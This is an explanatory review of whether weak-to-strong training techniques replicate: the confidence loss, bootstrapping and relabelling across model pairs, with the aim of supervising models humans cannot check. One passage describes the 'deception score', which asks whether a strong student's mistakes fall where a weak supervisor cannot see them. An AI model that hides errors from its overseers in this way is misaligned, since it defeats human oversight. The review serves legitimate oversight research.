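# Do published weak-to-strong training improvements hold up on other datasets and model pairs?

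## What is a weak-to-strong improvement, and how is it measured?

In weak-to-strong generalization, a large model learns a task from a smaller model's imperfect labels and ends up better at the task than the smaller model. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "true" or "false" for a statement. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the phenomenon in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and designed the experiment that most later studies copy. Researchers have since published many techniques meant to make the large model do better still. A weak-to-strong improvement is the increase in the large model's score when it is trained with one of these techniques instead of plain training on the same labels.

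Interest in weak-to-strong training comes from a worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to shape their AI assistants. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. This depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no rater could reliably check whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run. OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), describes humans as "weak supervisors" of such systems.

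In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to experiment on, so the OpenAI team proposed an analogy in which a small model takes the place of the human and a large model takes the place of the superhuman system. The large model might not outperform the small one, because its training rewards it for reproducing the small model's answers, including the mistakes. But it has already learned a great deal from a huge body of text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and may need the small model's answers only to identify which task people want done. According to theoretical work that *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) summarises, the large model learns those of the small model's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest.

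Burns and colleagues identify two ways the analogy fails. A future model trained on a lot of human writing may easily predict what a human rater would say, including the errors, whereas today's large models have had little training in imitating small ones. The pretraining text of today's models also contains human-level answers to many of the test tasks, so eliciting those answers may be artificially easy. Both differences would make the experimental results too optimistic about the problem the experiment stands for.

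### The experiment, step by step

The procedure needs one dataset with known true labels and two pretrained models of different sizes. It also uses finetuning, a shorter round of further training on a particular task.

1. Researchers split the training data in half and finetune the small model on one half, with the true labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels the other half, which it did not see in training. Its predictions are the weak labels. They are usually probabilities ("72% likely to be true") and not bare verdicts.
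3. Researchers finetune the large model on the weak labels. This model is the strong student.
4. They finetune a fresh copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with good supervision.
5. All three models take the same test, on held-out examples with true labels.

The first step splits the data because a model's predictions on its own training examples would overstate its ability. Researchers call the third step naive finetuning when it uses ordinary cross-entropy, the standard loss that penalises a model for giving low probability to the label's answer. Nearly every proposed technique changes the second or third step, for instance by discarding doubtful weak labels or adding a term to the loss.

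Burns and colleagues ran this procedure on three kinds of task. The largest group was 22 public natural language processing (NLP) datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects. They turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions and balanced the answers, so that guessing scores 50%. The chess task was to find the best first move in a puzzle, with 50,000 puzzles for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for the test. The weak label in chess was a single move rather than a probability. The third task, reward modelling, was to predict which of two chatbot responses a human labeller preferred, using OpenAI's own ChatGPT data. Reward modelling is the closest of the three to the real concern, since RLHF uses this kind of model.

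True labels are used to train the supervisor and the ceiling model and to score test answers. The student should not benefit from them, because nobody will have true labels for tasks that humans cannot judge. This rule is easy to break by accident. On the NLP tasks, Burns and colleagues found that a student's score on the true labels often peaked and then fell as the student began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the peak, which they call cheating, recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap between supervisor and ceiling than training to the end, and about 10 points more than the legitimate method of stopping according to the weak labels. They also say that they checked their methods against true labels many times during development. As a safeguard, they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the NLP tasks out of that process.

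### Performance gap recovered

To put the three scores on one scale, researchers use performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

In an invented example, the weak supervisor scores 0.70 on the test, the strong student 0.78 and the strong ceiling 0.90. The student has closed 0.08 of the 0.20 gap between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would get a PGR of 0, and one that did as well as the ceiling model would get 1. If some technique raised the same student's score to 0.82, PGR would rise to 0.60, an improvement of 0.20 in PGR, or four percentage points on the test.

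PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor, and it can exceed 1. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a PGR of 120.50% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model under an 8-billion-parameter supervisor. (Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) The word "ceiling" is a little misleading because a small model gets some examples right that the large model gets wrong even after training on true labels, and a student can in principle gain both kinds of knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) puts the usual ceiling, averaged over 15 language datasets, 11.2 percentage points above the untrained student, and the level possible with both kinds of knowledge 14.1 points above it.

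PGR is not meaningful when the supervisor outscores the ceiling model, because the formula's denominator becomes negative. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, found this on the commonsense dataset HellaSwag, where a Mistral 7B supervisor scored 0.894 and the Llama 3 8B ceiling scored 0.891. They treat PGR as invalid there. PGR is also unstable when the ceiling outscores the supervisor by only a small margin.

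Studies also differ in which score they put into the formula. Burns and colleagues use accuracy, the share of test examples a model gets right, and so do Guo and Yang. The research group EleutherAI uses ROC AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A student may rank examples well but place the boundary between "yes" and "no" badly, which lowers its accuracy but not its ROC AUC. PGRs computed from the two scores are therefore not directly comparable.

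### What naive finetuning achieves

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, which share a general design and pretraining text and span seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. PGR for naive finetuning was above zero in almost every combination of task, supervisor and student, but its size depended heavily on the task.

On the NLP datasets, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was more than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% with the largest students. PGR rose with both supervisor size and student size. For the hardest combination, the smallest supervisor with the largest student, the median PGR across datasets was about 25%.

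On chess, by contrast, PGR fell as the student grew for any given supervisor. It could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than a model of the same size without finetuning. PGR doesn't measure this because its formula leaves out the student's performance before finetuning. On reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

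Outsiders could not train the models behind these results, and some of the data were private, so it is important that others have repeated the experiment with open models. In 2024 EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has sixteen times as many parameters, on 25 datasets, including the 22 from the OpenAI study. All the models scored almost perfectly on four datasets, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21. EleutherAI's default loss included the auxiliary confidence term that Burns and colleagues had proposed, so this is not strictly a result about naive finetuning, but the term made little difference at this scale. EleutherAI concludes that the basic effect is consistent across NLP tasks.

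The experiments in *Great Models Think Alike* also used the confidence loss but covered more model pairs. There were twelve, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Across 180 training runs, the untrained students averaged 75.1% accuracy. Compared with them, the supervisors scored 4.1 points higher, the trained students 7.4 points higher and the ceiling models 11.2 points higher. These averages give a PGR of about 0.46.

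Guo and Yang's results are less consistent. They finetuned four pairs of models, all between 7 and 13 billion parameters, to write out answers on four datasets. Of the 16 combinations, the naive student beat its supervisor in nine and fell short in seven. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements, it fell short with every pair. One likely reason is that the two models in each pair were close in ability, which left the student little to gain. That can't fully explain the results, because on ETHICS a Llama 2 13B student scored 0.672, below its supervisor's 0.790, even though its ceiling of 0.842 left it room to improve.

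A student can also do worse than its supervisor when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained supervisors on ordinary ImageNet images and then had them label images with artificial corruptions. The naive student did worse on 11 of the 19 types of corruption. This setup is closer than the standard experiment to the situation of a human expert who must judge cases outside their experience.

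*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) still uses this experiment. It pairs Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher with a newer 4-billion-parameter student on chat preferences, maths and code. Most of its hand-tuned baselines, including plain training on weak labels, reached a PGR of only about 0.2.

### Two different things to replicate

The evidence so far shows that weak-to-strong generalization itself largely replicates, at least where the supervisor is familiar with the kind of data it labels and the student is clearly the more capable model. It doesn't show whether the techniques meant to increase this generalization also replicate, because a positive PGR only means that the student outperformed its supervisor. Testing a technique requires comparing two students, one trained with the technique and one with naive finetuning, using the same model pair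 and the same data.

In the invented example, naive finetuning gave a student score of 0.78 and a PGR of 0.40. Suppose that another technique, run on the same models and data, gives a student score of 0.76 and a PGR of 0.30. Someone who saw only the second PGR would know that the student comfortably beat its supervisor, but not that the technique did worse than naive finetuning.

A fair comparison must also account for any gain that a technique gives the ceiling model. One technique that Burns and colleagues tried on reward modelling was an extra round of training on the text of the chatbot responses, without the human preferences. This also raised the ceiling model's score, so they measured PGR against a ceiling model that had gone through the same extra round. With the old ceiling, part of a general improvement in the large model would have been counted as better use of weak labels.

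EleutherAI's experiments showed weak-to-strong generalization on every informative dataset, but none of the training changes the team tried consistently strengthened it. The team suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the student can do on these tasks, and cautions that larger models could behave differently.

Burns and colleagues warned that "None of our methods work consistently in all settings", and described their techniques as proofs of concept, not practical solutions. A different technique worked best on each task. On NLP it was the auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. On chess it was bootstrapping, which passes the supervision up through models of intermediate size. On reward modelling it was the extra round of training on the response text.

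## Does the confidence loss help beyond the models it was proposed on?

Burns and colleagues reported their largest improvement with the auxiliary confidence loss, using a weak supervisor and a much larger strong student. Later researchers tested the loss on open models much closer in size and found small, sometimes negative effects. The loss also did little for closely matched models in OpenAI's original experiments, so the later results narrow the original claim without refuting it. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a test with the original size gap.

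### How the loss works

To keep the student from copying wrong labels, the confidence loss counts the student's own answer as part of the label:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded prediction

loss = cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the target

The weak label and the student's prediction are both probabilities that the answer is "yes". The rounded prediction is 1 if the student leans towards "yes" and 0 if it leans towards "no". The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and α = 0 gives naive finetuning. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the loss can also be written as (1 − α) times the cross-entropy against the weak label plus α times the cross-entropy against the rounded prediction. The second, "auxiliary" term is smallest when the student is certain of the answer it already favours.

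Suppose the weak label for some statement is 0.4, a hesitant "no", while the student predicts 0.8, a fairly firm "yes" that rounds to 1. With α = 0.5, the confidence loss gives a target of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. Naive finetuning would use 0.4 as the target, and enough training towards it would turn the student's "yes" into a "no". The confidence loss also pushes the student's prediction down less strongly. For cross-entropy, the gradient on the model's raw output equals the prediction minus the target, which is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 with naive finetuning and 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 with the confidence loss.

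The target is 0.7 whether or not the statement is true, because the formula doesn't use the true answer. The loss therefore protects a correct answer from a wrong weak label if the statement is true, and a mistake from a correct weak label if it is false. If the student had started at 0.3, its prediction would have rounded to 0 and the target would have been 0.2, so the same weak label would have pushed it further towards "no".

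Whether this helps on balance depends on which model is right more often when the two disagree. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, and the student is right more often if its overall accuracy is higher. The difference between the number of disagreements each model gets right, as a share of all examples, equals the difference between their accuracies. A student that is far more accurate than its supervisor therefore has many more correct answers than mistakes to protect, while one that is only slightly more accurate protects almost as many mistakes as correct answers. The benefit could plausibly depend on model size, but this doesn't settle how large the gain will be, because naive finetuning already lets the student ignore some wrong labels.

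Two further parts of the method keep the student from reinforcing arbitrary answers. One is a warm-up, in which Burns and colleagues raise α linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, to a final value of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for all others. The weak labels have the most influence during this period. For example, if the weak label is 0.1 and the student's prediction rounds to 1 ("yes"), the target is 0.325 at α = 0.25, which is still a "no", but it rises to 0.55 at α = 0.5 and 0.775 at α = 0.75. Once α reaches 0.5, no weak label can pull the target below 0.5 for an example on which the student's prediction rounds to 1. That prediction can still change, but only through what the student learns from other examples.

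For the other safeguard, Burns and colleagues choose the rounding cut-off separately for each batch (the group of examples the model processes between updates) so that exactly half of the predictions count as "yes". For predictions of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, a cut-off between 0.60 and 0.70 gives two of each answer. If the cut-off were fixed at 0.5, a student that gave nearly every example a probability a little above 0.5, as may happen early in training, would be trained to say "yes" to everything.

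This rule assumes that half the true answers are "yes". That held on the NLP datasets because the researchers had used the true labels to balance the classes, which gives the student a small amount of true information that the naive student doesn't get. Burns and colleagues found that the balancing made little difference for most model pairs and datasets but improved results significantly in a few settings. In experiments with related confidence losses, they got negative results when the classes were very unequal or when they left the balancing out. When classes are not balanced, they recommend estimating the share of "yes" answers from the weak labels. They describe the mechanism as practical only for tasks with few possible answers, so it doesn't carry over directly to chess, where the answer is a move, or to writing out a solution.

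The code that Burns and colleagues released does estimate the share from the weak labels. If the supervisor's average probability of "yes" in a batch is 0.3, the top 30% of the student's predictions round to "yes". The warm-up also differs from the published description. It takes up 10% of training instead of 20%, and α rises from 0 to only 0.05 before jumping to 0.5 in a single step. Anyone who re-tests the method with this code is therefore testing a slightly different version. The difference in warm-up may matter, since the loss needs careful tuning of that phase according to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025).

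That work also offers a theoretical reason to expect confidence to help. It derives an upper limit on the student's expected error, equal to the supervisor's error, minus a measure of how far the student departs from the supervisor, plus the entropy of the student's predictions, plus a residual. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest at a prediction of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. A more confident student therefore has a smaller upper limit on its error if the other terms stay the same. In practice they don't, since making a student more confident also changes how far it departs from its supervisor. The student can also be confidently wrong, provided its error stays within the limit. The theory supports trying the loss but doesn't predict which model pairs will benefit.

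### The original result

Burns and colleagues tested the loss on their 22 yes-or-no NLP datasets. They trained all models for two passes through the data, stopping a student's training early based on its accuracy on held-out weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR across the datasets rose from about 25% under naive finetuning to nearly 80% with the loss. A GPT-2-level supervisor thus brought GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's performance.

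The confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students. It also failed to help, or made results worse, on datasets where larger models score lower than smaller ones even after training on true labels. This fits how the loss works, because the large student's own predictions are a poor guide on those datasets. On most other datasets, the loss greatly improved results when the gap between supervisor and student was large, and on many the student nearly matched the strong ceiling.

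The held-out models and datasets give some protection against a lucky result. The researchers tuned their methods only on smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets, while the headline comparison uses GPT-4 as the student and covers all 22. A gain that came from picking the best of many settings would probably have shrunk on a model and datasets not used in tuning.

The benefit grew with student size, but the largest students used α = 0.75 and the others 0.5, so the results don't separate the effect of size from the effect of a higher α. Researchers who find that the loss hurts on a particular dataset also can't check whether it hurt there originally, because OpenAI replaced the dataset names in its plots with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality.

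Other measurements support the proposed explanation that the loss stops the student from copying mistakes. The confidence loss lowered the agreement between student and supervisor, mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong, and it reduced overfitting to the weak labels. In a few of the most successful settings, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. Burns and colleagues also tried giving students five weakly labeled examples in the prompt instead of finetuning them. For the largest students, this matched or beat naive finetuning on average over seven tasks, but finetuning with the confidence loss generally beat both.

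One experiment changed the task instead of the models. To test the concern that future models will easily imitate their supervisors, the team made imitation trivial by adding the weak supervisor's prediction to every prompt. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the ordinary tasks to 0.002 for naive finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 for the confidence loss. The researchers note that the loss still achieved real gains on several datasets, but the uncertainty they give for its average is ±0.108, more than twice the average. Even with the largest gap between models, the benefit seems to depend on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy.

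### EleutherAI's re-test

EleutherAI also ran the most complete independent comparison of the loss with plain cross-entropy, using the same Qwen1.5 0.5B supervisor and Llama 3 8B student as in its basic experiment and 21 of that experiment's 25 datasets. It left out the four on which every model was close to perfect (OpenBookQA and three parts of ETHICS). The 25 are OpenAI's 22, a second version of one of them (SciQ, a set of science questions, included with and without its supporting text) and two additions.

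EleutherAI's training recipe was similar to OpenAI's but not identical. It used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small adjustment to each layer. It trained for three epochs, with early stopping based on the student's ROC AUC on held-out weak labels. Because the model processed one example at a time, EleutherAI set the cut-off for rounding its predictions at the median of the 32 most recent ones.

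| | Burns and colleagues | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute | Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B |
| Informative datasets | 22 | 21 |
| Finetuning | All weights, 2 epochs | LoRA, 3 epochs |
| Final α | 0.75 for the largest students, otherwise 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of "yes" in rounding | Half of each batch | Half of the last 32 predictions |
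| Score | Accuracy | ROC AUC |
| Confidence loss against naive finetuning | Median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% at the largest gap; slightly worse for small students | Better on 16 of 21 datasets; p = .135 and p = .079 |

The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. EleutherAI ran two tests on the differences between the losses on each dataset. A paired t-test, which is based on the average difference, gave p = .135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and is less sensitive to extreme ones, gave p = .079. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the loss had no real effect. Both are above the conventional limit of .05, even though EleutherAI used one-sided tests, which test only for an improvement. The team calls this weak evidence that the loss helps on a typical dataset of this kind.

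EleutherAI also tried two other losses built on the same idea. The first keeps the mixed target but doesn't round the student's prediction, which turns the auxiliary term into a penalty on the student's entropy. At a prediction of 0.55, a rounded target of 1 produces a gradient of 0.45 towards "yes", whereas the entropy penalty produces only about 0.05. At 0.90, the rounded target produces 0.10 and the penalty about 0.20. The entropy version therefore mostly pushes already confident predictions further towards 0 or 1, and has little effect on predictions near 0.5.

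The second variant, the confidence-window loss, uses ordinary cross-entropy but trains only on examples where the student is unsure. With a window of 0.3, training skips every example to which the student gives a probability below 0.2 or above 0.8. EleutherAI set the window to the median confidence of the weak labels. Like the confidence loss, the window loss limits the influence of weak labels on a confident student, but it drops the examples instead of changing their targets.

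EleutherAI found none of the three losses convincingly better than cross-entropy. Of all the changes it made to training, including those that did not involve the loss, only the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent gain. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI also had less success with variants of the confidence loss. An entropy penalty and a similar penalty based on the squared distance from 0.5 both helped in early experiments with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, but in full finetuning they generally did less well than the rounded version. A third alternative, which multiplied the two models' probabilities instead of averaging them, consistently beat naive finetuning on two datasets but fell well short of the main loss. It needs no batch-wide cut-off, so it might work on tasks with open-ended answers.

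### Is this a failed replication?

The two studies used mostly the same datasets but models of very different sizes. The choice of data therefore doesn't obviously explain the contrast between "25% to nearly 80%" and "p = .135". That contrast could easily be read as a failure to replicate the original finding, but the difference in model size might also explain it.

EleutherAI estimated its models' positions on OpenAI's scale, which measures a model's pretraining compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. It assumed that GPT-4 has roughly 2 trillion parameters and that developers increase pretraining text in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On those assumptions, the student, Llama 3 8B, has 0.4% of GPT-4's parameters and about 0.0016% of its compute. The supervisor has about one sixteen-millionth of GPT-4's compute, which is close to the bottom of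 OpenAI's range. The student therefore has 256 times the supervisor's compute, a gap of 2.4 orders of magnitude, compared with seven in the original headline result.

The confidence loss has little effect in that region of the original plot. EleutherAI marked the region on OpenAI's figure and made the same point about its own results. If anything, 16 wins out of 21 is slightly better than you would expect from the original report, where small students did a little worse with the loss than without it. The re-test agrees with the original where the two overlap, but it did not cover the large students that produced the headline number.

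The estimate is rough because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text would sit higher on the scale than its parameter count suggests. But the estimate gives GPT-4 more than 60,000 times the compute of EleutherAI's student, so the error would have to be enormous to close the gap.

Other differences between the setups could have hidden a gain, but they look less important. EleutherAI measured ROC AUC, which, unlike accuracy, would miss any part of OpenAI's gain that came from the batch cut-off helping the student place the line between "yes" and "no". This is unlikely to account for much, since the balancing made little difference for most of OpenAI's model pairs. LoRA might also limit how closely a student can fit wrong labels, leaving fewer errors for the confidence loss to correct. But Burns and colleagues tried LoRA for this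 and saw no improvement over ordinary finetuning at any LoRA size. A less explored difference is that OpenAI's models shared a design and a pretraining dataset, whereas EleutherAI's came from two companies. A Qwen model's mistakes may be easier or harder for a Llama model to copy than a smaller Llama's would be.

The re-test covers only one supervisor and one student, which is the strongest reason not to read too much into it in either direction. Its twenty-one datasets show how much the effect varies across tasks for that pair, but not how much it varies across pairs, where Burns and colleagues found the largest differences. A second student of the same size might have moved the average up or down.

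The other published comparisons on open models also cover only limited size gaps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* compared the confidence loss with cross-entropy on two datasets of preferences between chatbot responses, with six model pairs on each. The confidence loss did better for all six pairs on one dataset and worse for five of six on the other, mostly by less than one percentage point. The widest Qwen pair had models of 1.8 and 14 billion parameters. Jeon and colleagues, who took the loss from OpenAI's original implementation, used it on text with two pairs, in which models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters supervised models of 7 and 8 billion, respectively. None of these pairs is wider than EleutherAI's factor of sixteen in parameters, so they add datasets and model families but no evidence about large gaps.

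### The missing test at a large gap

Repeating the original experiment is difficult because changing the loss requires access to the student's weights, or at least a training service that accepts a custom loss, and outsiders have neither for the GPT models. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) used GPT-4o mini as the student and so could not change the loss. Instead, it included every training question twice, once with the weak teacher's answer and once with an answer from the strong model. Ordinary training on this doubled data resembles the confidence loss with α = 0.5, because the total loss weighs the two answers equally. One difference is that the strong model's answers stay fixed, whereas the rounded predictions in the confidence loss change as the student learns.

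This substitute made the student more accurate, but the student learned less of the style that the weak teacher was supposed to pass on. Yes-or-no datasets can't show this problem, because the supervisor only has to indicate a question the student can already answer, so it mostly helps for the student to keep its earlier beliefs. When the supervisor has something new to teach, such as a way of answering that its users want, keeping earlier answers works against the purpose of the training. The experiment is only indirect evidence about the confidence loss, since it used a substitute for the method and a different kind of task.

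OpenAI's public code comes closest to a large-gap test on open models. It is a re-implementation of the paper's code, and Burns and colleagues warn that it is not well tested and uses somewhat different settings. In their experience, it gives qualitatively similar results "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds". (A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, so several seeds show how much of a result is chance.) The accompanying plotting notebook lists models from GPT-2, with about 0.12 billion parameters, to Qwen 14B, which has more than 100 times as many. By EleutherAI's rule, that is a gap of about four orders of magnitude in compute, between the gaps for EleutherAI's pair and OpenAI's extreme one. But the report of similar results isn't an independent measurement of the confidence loss, because it comes from the method's developers and covers the codebase as a whole,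 with expected results for only two datasets.

Under EleutherAI's rule, seven orders of magnitude in compute correspond to a factor of about 3,200 in parameters, so a full re-test with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor would need a student of about 1.6 trillion. A 0.1-billion-parameter supervisor would reduce this to roughly 320 billion, still far larger than any student in the open comparisons. Smaller experiments could at least show whether the benefit starts to grow with student size, if they held α fixed and tested each student under several supervisors. In the original results, the student's size, its distance from the supervisor and α all rose together, so it is unclear which of them the gain depends on.

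## Does bootstrapping help outside chess?

Bootstrapping bridges a large gap between supervisor and student with a series of models of intermediate size. Burns and colleagues found that it clearly helped on chess puzzles, helped a little on NLP tasks and did not help with reward modelling. Later studies on language tasks report partial benefits. Some other experiments sound like re-tests of bootstrapping but are not, because the student relabels data for a new copy of itself rather than for a larger model.

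### How bootstrapping works

The idea is older than weak-to-strong experiments. Alignment researchers had suggested that people could first align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, use it to help align a more capable one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tested this with chains of four pretrained models, here called A, B, C and D from smallest to largest:

1. Researchers finetune A on true labels. A then labels a new set of examples.
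2. They finetune B on A's labels, and B labels another new set.
3. They finetune C on B's labels, and C labels a third set.
4. They finetune D, the strong student, on C's labels.

Only A trains on true labels. Naive finetuning would skip B and C and train D directly on A's labels. Each step uses new examples for the same reason that the basic experiment splits its data. B has already trained on A's labels for the first set, so its own labels for that set would partly repeat A's mistakes.

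An invented example shows how much the small steps could add. Suppose A, B, C and D would score 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 after training on true labels. If D learns directly from A and recovers 10% of the gap, it scores 0.43. Now suppose each model learns from the one before it and recovers 40% of the gap between its supervisor's score and its own ceiling. B then scores 0.44, C about 0.50 and D about 0.58. Measured against A, D's PGR is 0.61 instead of 0.10.

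### The chess experiment

The puzzles came from the chess website Lichess. Each model read the moves leading up to a position as text and had to write the best next move. Every step in the chain used a new set of 50,000 puzzles, and every model trained for five passes through its data without early stopping.

With naive finetuning, student accuracy levelled off as the gap between student and supervisor widened. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising with student size, and PGR improved most for the largest students.

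The small steps themselves may not account for all of this gain, for two reasons. First, the chain's three rounds use 150,000 puzzles without true labels, while naive finetuning uses 50,000. D trains on 50,000 in both cases, but in the chain, B and C first train on another 100,000.

The other reason is that the baseline, naive finetuning, made some students worse at chess when their supervisors were much weaker. The large models already had considerable skill before any finetuning because they had read many chess games during pretraining, all between players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of at least 1800, though people don't always play the best moves. Part of bootstrapping's advantage may come from avoiding this loss of skill, which is useful but different from drawing out more of what the model knows. Comparing each student with the same model before finetuning,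 as Burns and colleagues also did, is the stricter test.

### Why chess might be a special case

Burns and colleagues ran only preliminary bootstrapping experiments on NLP tasks and reward modelling. They saw small improvements on the NLP tasks and none on reward modelling. They argue that several small steps can beat one large step when PGR falls as the gap between the weak and strong models grows, as it did on chess. On NLP tasks and reward modelling, PGR rose or stayed roughly constant, which removes the reason for taking small steps.

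This explanation fits all three results but seems incomplete, because simple arithmetic predicts some gain even when PGR is constant. If every student in the invented example recovers 10% of the gap to its ceiling, whatever the size of the gap, D scores 0.43 when it learns directly from A. In a chain, B scores 0.41, C about 0.43 and D about 0.46, which raises D's PGR from 0.10 to 0.19. But reward modelling, which had a PGR of about 10%, showed no improvement from bootstrapping.

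The preliminary experiments may have been too noisy to detect a gain of this size. Another possibility is that B and C are worse supervisors than their scores suggest. An ordinary supervisor learns from true labels, so it doesn't inherit another model's mistakes. B learned some of its mistakes from A, which shows that a pretrained model can pick them up, and C probably can too. Inherited errors may therefore be easy to copy, and in the imitation experiment by Burns and colleagues, students had almost no PGR when the supervisor's errors were easy to copy.

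### Re-tests on language tasks

Two studies outside OpenAI have tested bootstrapping in the strict sense, with a larger model at each step, on language tasks. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, used pairs of chatbot responses in which the harmless response is the preferred one. They used a weak model to supervise one intermediate model, which then supervised Mistral 7B, so their chain had one step fewer than OpenAI's.

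The paper mainly examines which examples a student gets wrong. It compares a student trained on weak labels for harmlessness alone with one trained on the same labels plus a conflicting goal, such as being helpful. Of the examples that the first student gets right and the second gets wrong, the "deception score" is the share that the strong model knows how to answer and the weak supervisor doesn't. A model "knows" an answer if it gives it with high confidence after training on true labels. A high score is a problem for oversight because the supervisor can't notice mistakes on questions it doesn't understand.

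Yang and colleagues found that the deception score rises with the capability gap between the models, which is a reason to try smaller steps. Adding an intermediate model improved generalization and lowered the score, but they call its effectiveness limited, with a lot of room for improvement. A high score doesn't establish deception, because the score counts errors by where they occur, and a student can lose accuracy on hard questions without any strategy to mislead its supervisor. A lower score doesn't imply a higher PGR either, because a student could make more mistakes overall while making a smaller share of them where its supervisor can't see them.

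*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* describes bootstrapping from a weak model through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini. The intermediate step preserved some of the final student's accuracy, but the weak supervision still corrupted the student too much.

Other examples from the same work suggest how this happens. The researchers tried to teach a strong model a new persona, such as a pirate's way of talking, using answers from a weak model that had the style but often got facts wrong. Falcon 7B's pirate answer named John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when it was Paul Newman. After finetuning on Falcon's answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to list words that rhyme with "instruct", which the original version could do. It only replied, in pirate speech, that it would help. Such a model can pass the pirate style to the next model in a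 chain, but it will also pass on some of its poor answers.

Both re-tests are small. Together they suggest that bootstrapping can help somewhat outside chess, but they don't show anything like the steady rise in accuracy it produced in chess. Jeon and colleagues also used bootstrapping as a baseline in their distribution-shift experiments.

### Relabelling by a model of the same size

Researchers can also use a student that has outperformed its supervisor to relabel the student's training data, then train a fresh copy of the same model on the new labels. This resembles bootstrapping but leaves out its main feature, the use of progressively larger models, so poor results from it are not evidence against the chess finding.

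EleutherAI tried strong-to-strong training, its name for training a new student on the previous student's labels, with Llama 3 8B. It relabelled the training set twice and found no consistent improvement over the original student. There was good reason to expect a gain. If the first student is better than its supervisor, its labels are better than the original ones. A second student that copies those labels perfectly will do no worse than the first, and one that copies everything except some of the errors, as students of weak supervisors often do, will do better.

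Errors can survive this process because the second student starts from the same pretrained weights as the first, so both will probably tend toward the same wrong answers. EleutherAI also had the student relabel examples it had already trained on, where it may have memorised some of the supervisor's mistakes. OpenAI's chess chain avoided this memorisation problem by using new puzzles at every step.

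Repeated relabelling also has a cost. EleutherAI warns that after many rounds the student might end up with whatever answer comes most naturally to it, whether or not that has anything to do with the task. The simplified mathematical model in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* makes this easy to see. There, finetuning on weak labels produces a compromise between the supervisor and the student's pretrained state:

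student after training = 1/(1 + η) × supervisor + η/(1 + η) × pretrained student

The number η describes how strongly finetuning keeps the student close to its starting point. With η = 1, the first student is an equal mix of its supervisor and its pretrained self. If a fresh copy then learns from this student's labels, the original supervisor's share falls to a quarter, and after another round to an eighth. The supervisor's errors fade, but so does its information about which task people want done. Bootstrapping through larger models shrinks the supervisor's share in the same way, but each new model adds the knowledge of a larger pretrained model, a source of improvement that relabelling lacks.

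### Relabelling across several abilities

Accuracy fell in a more extensive test of relabelling. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, trained each student on eight datasets at once, covering maths problems, reasoning about time, planning, fact-checking, commonsense questions, logical inference, general facts and science. Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters supervised Qwen1.5 models with 1.8, 4 and 7 billion respectively. The models wrote out their answers, which counted as correct only if they matched the true answer exactly.

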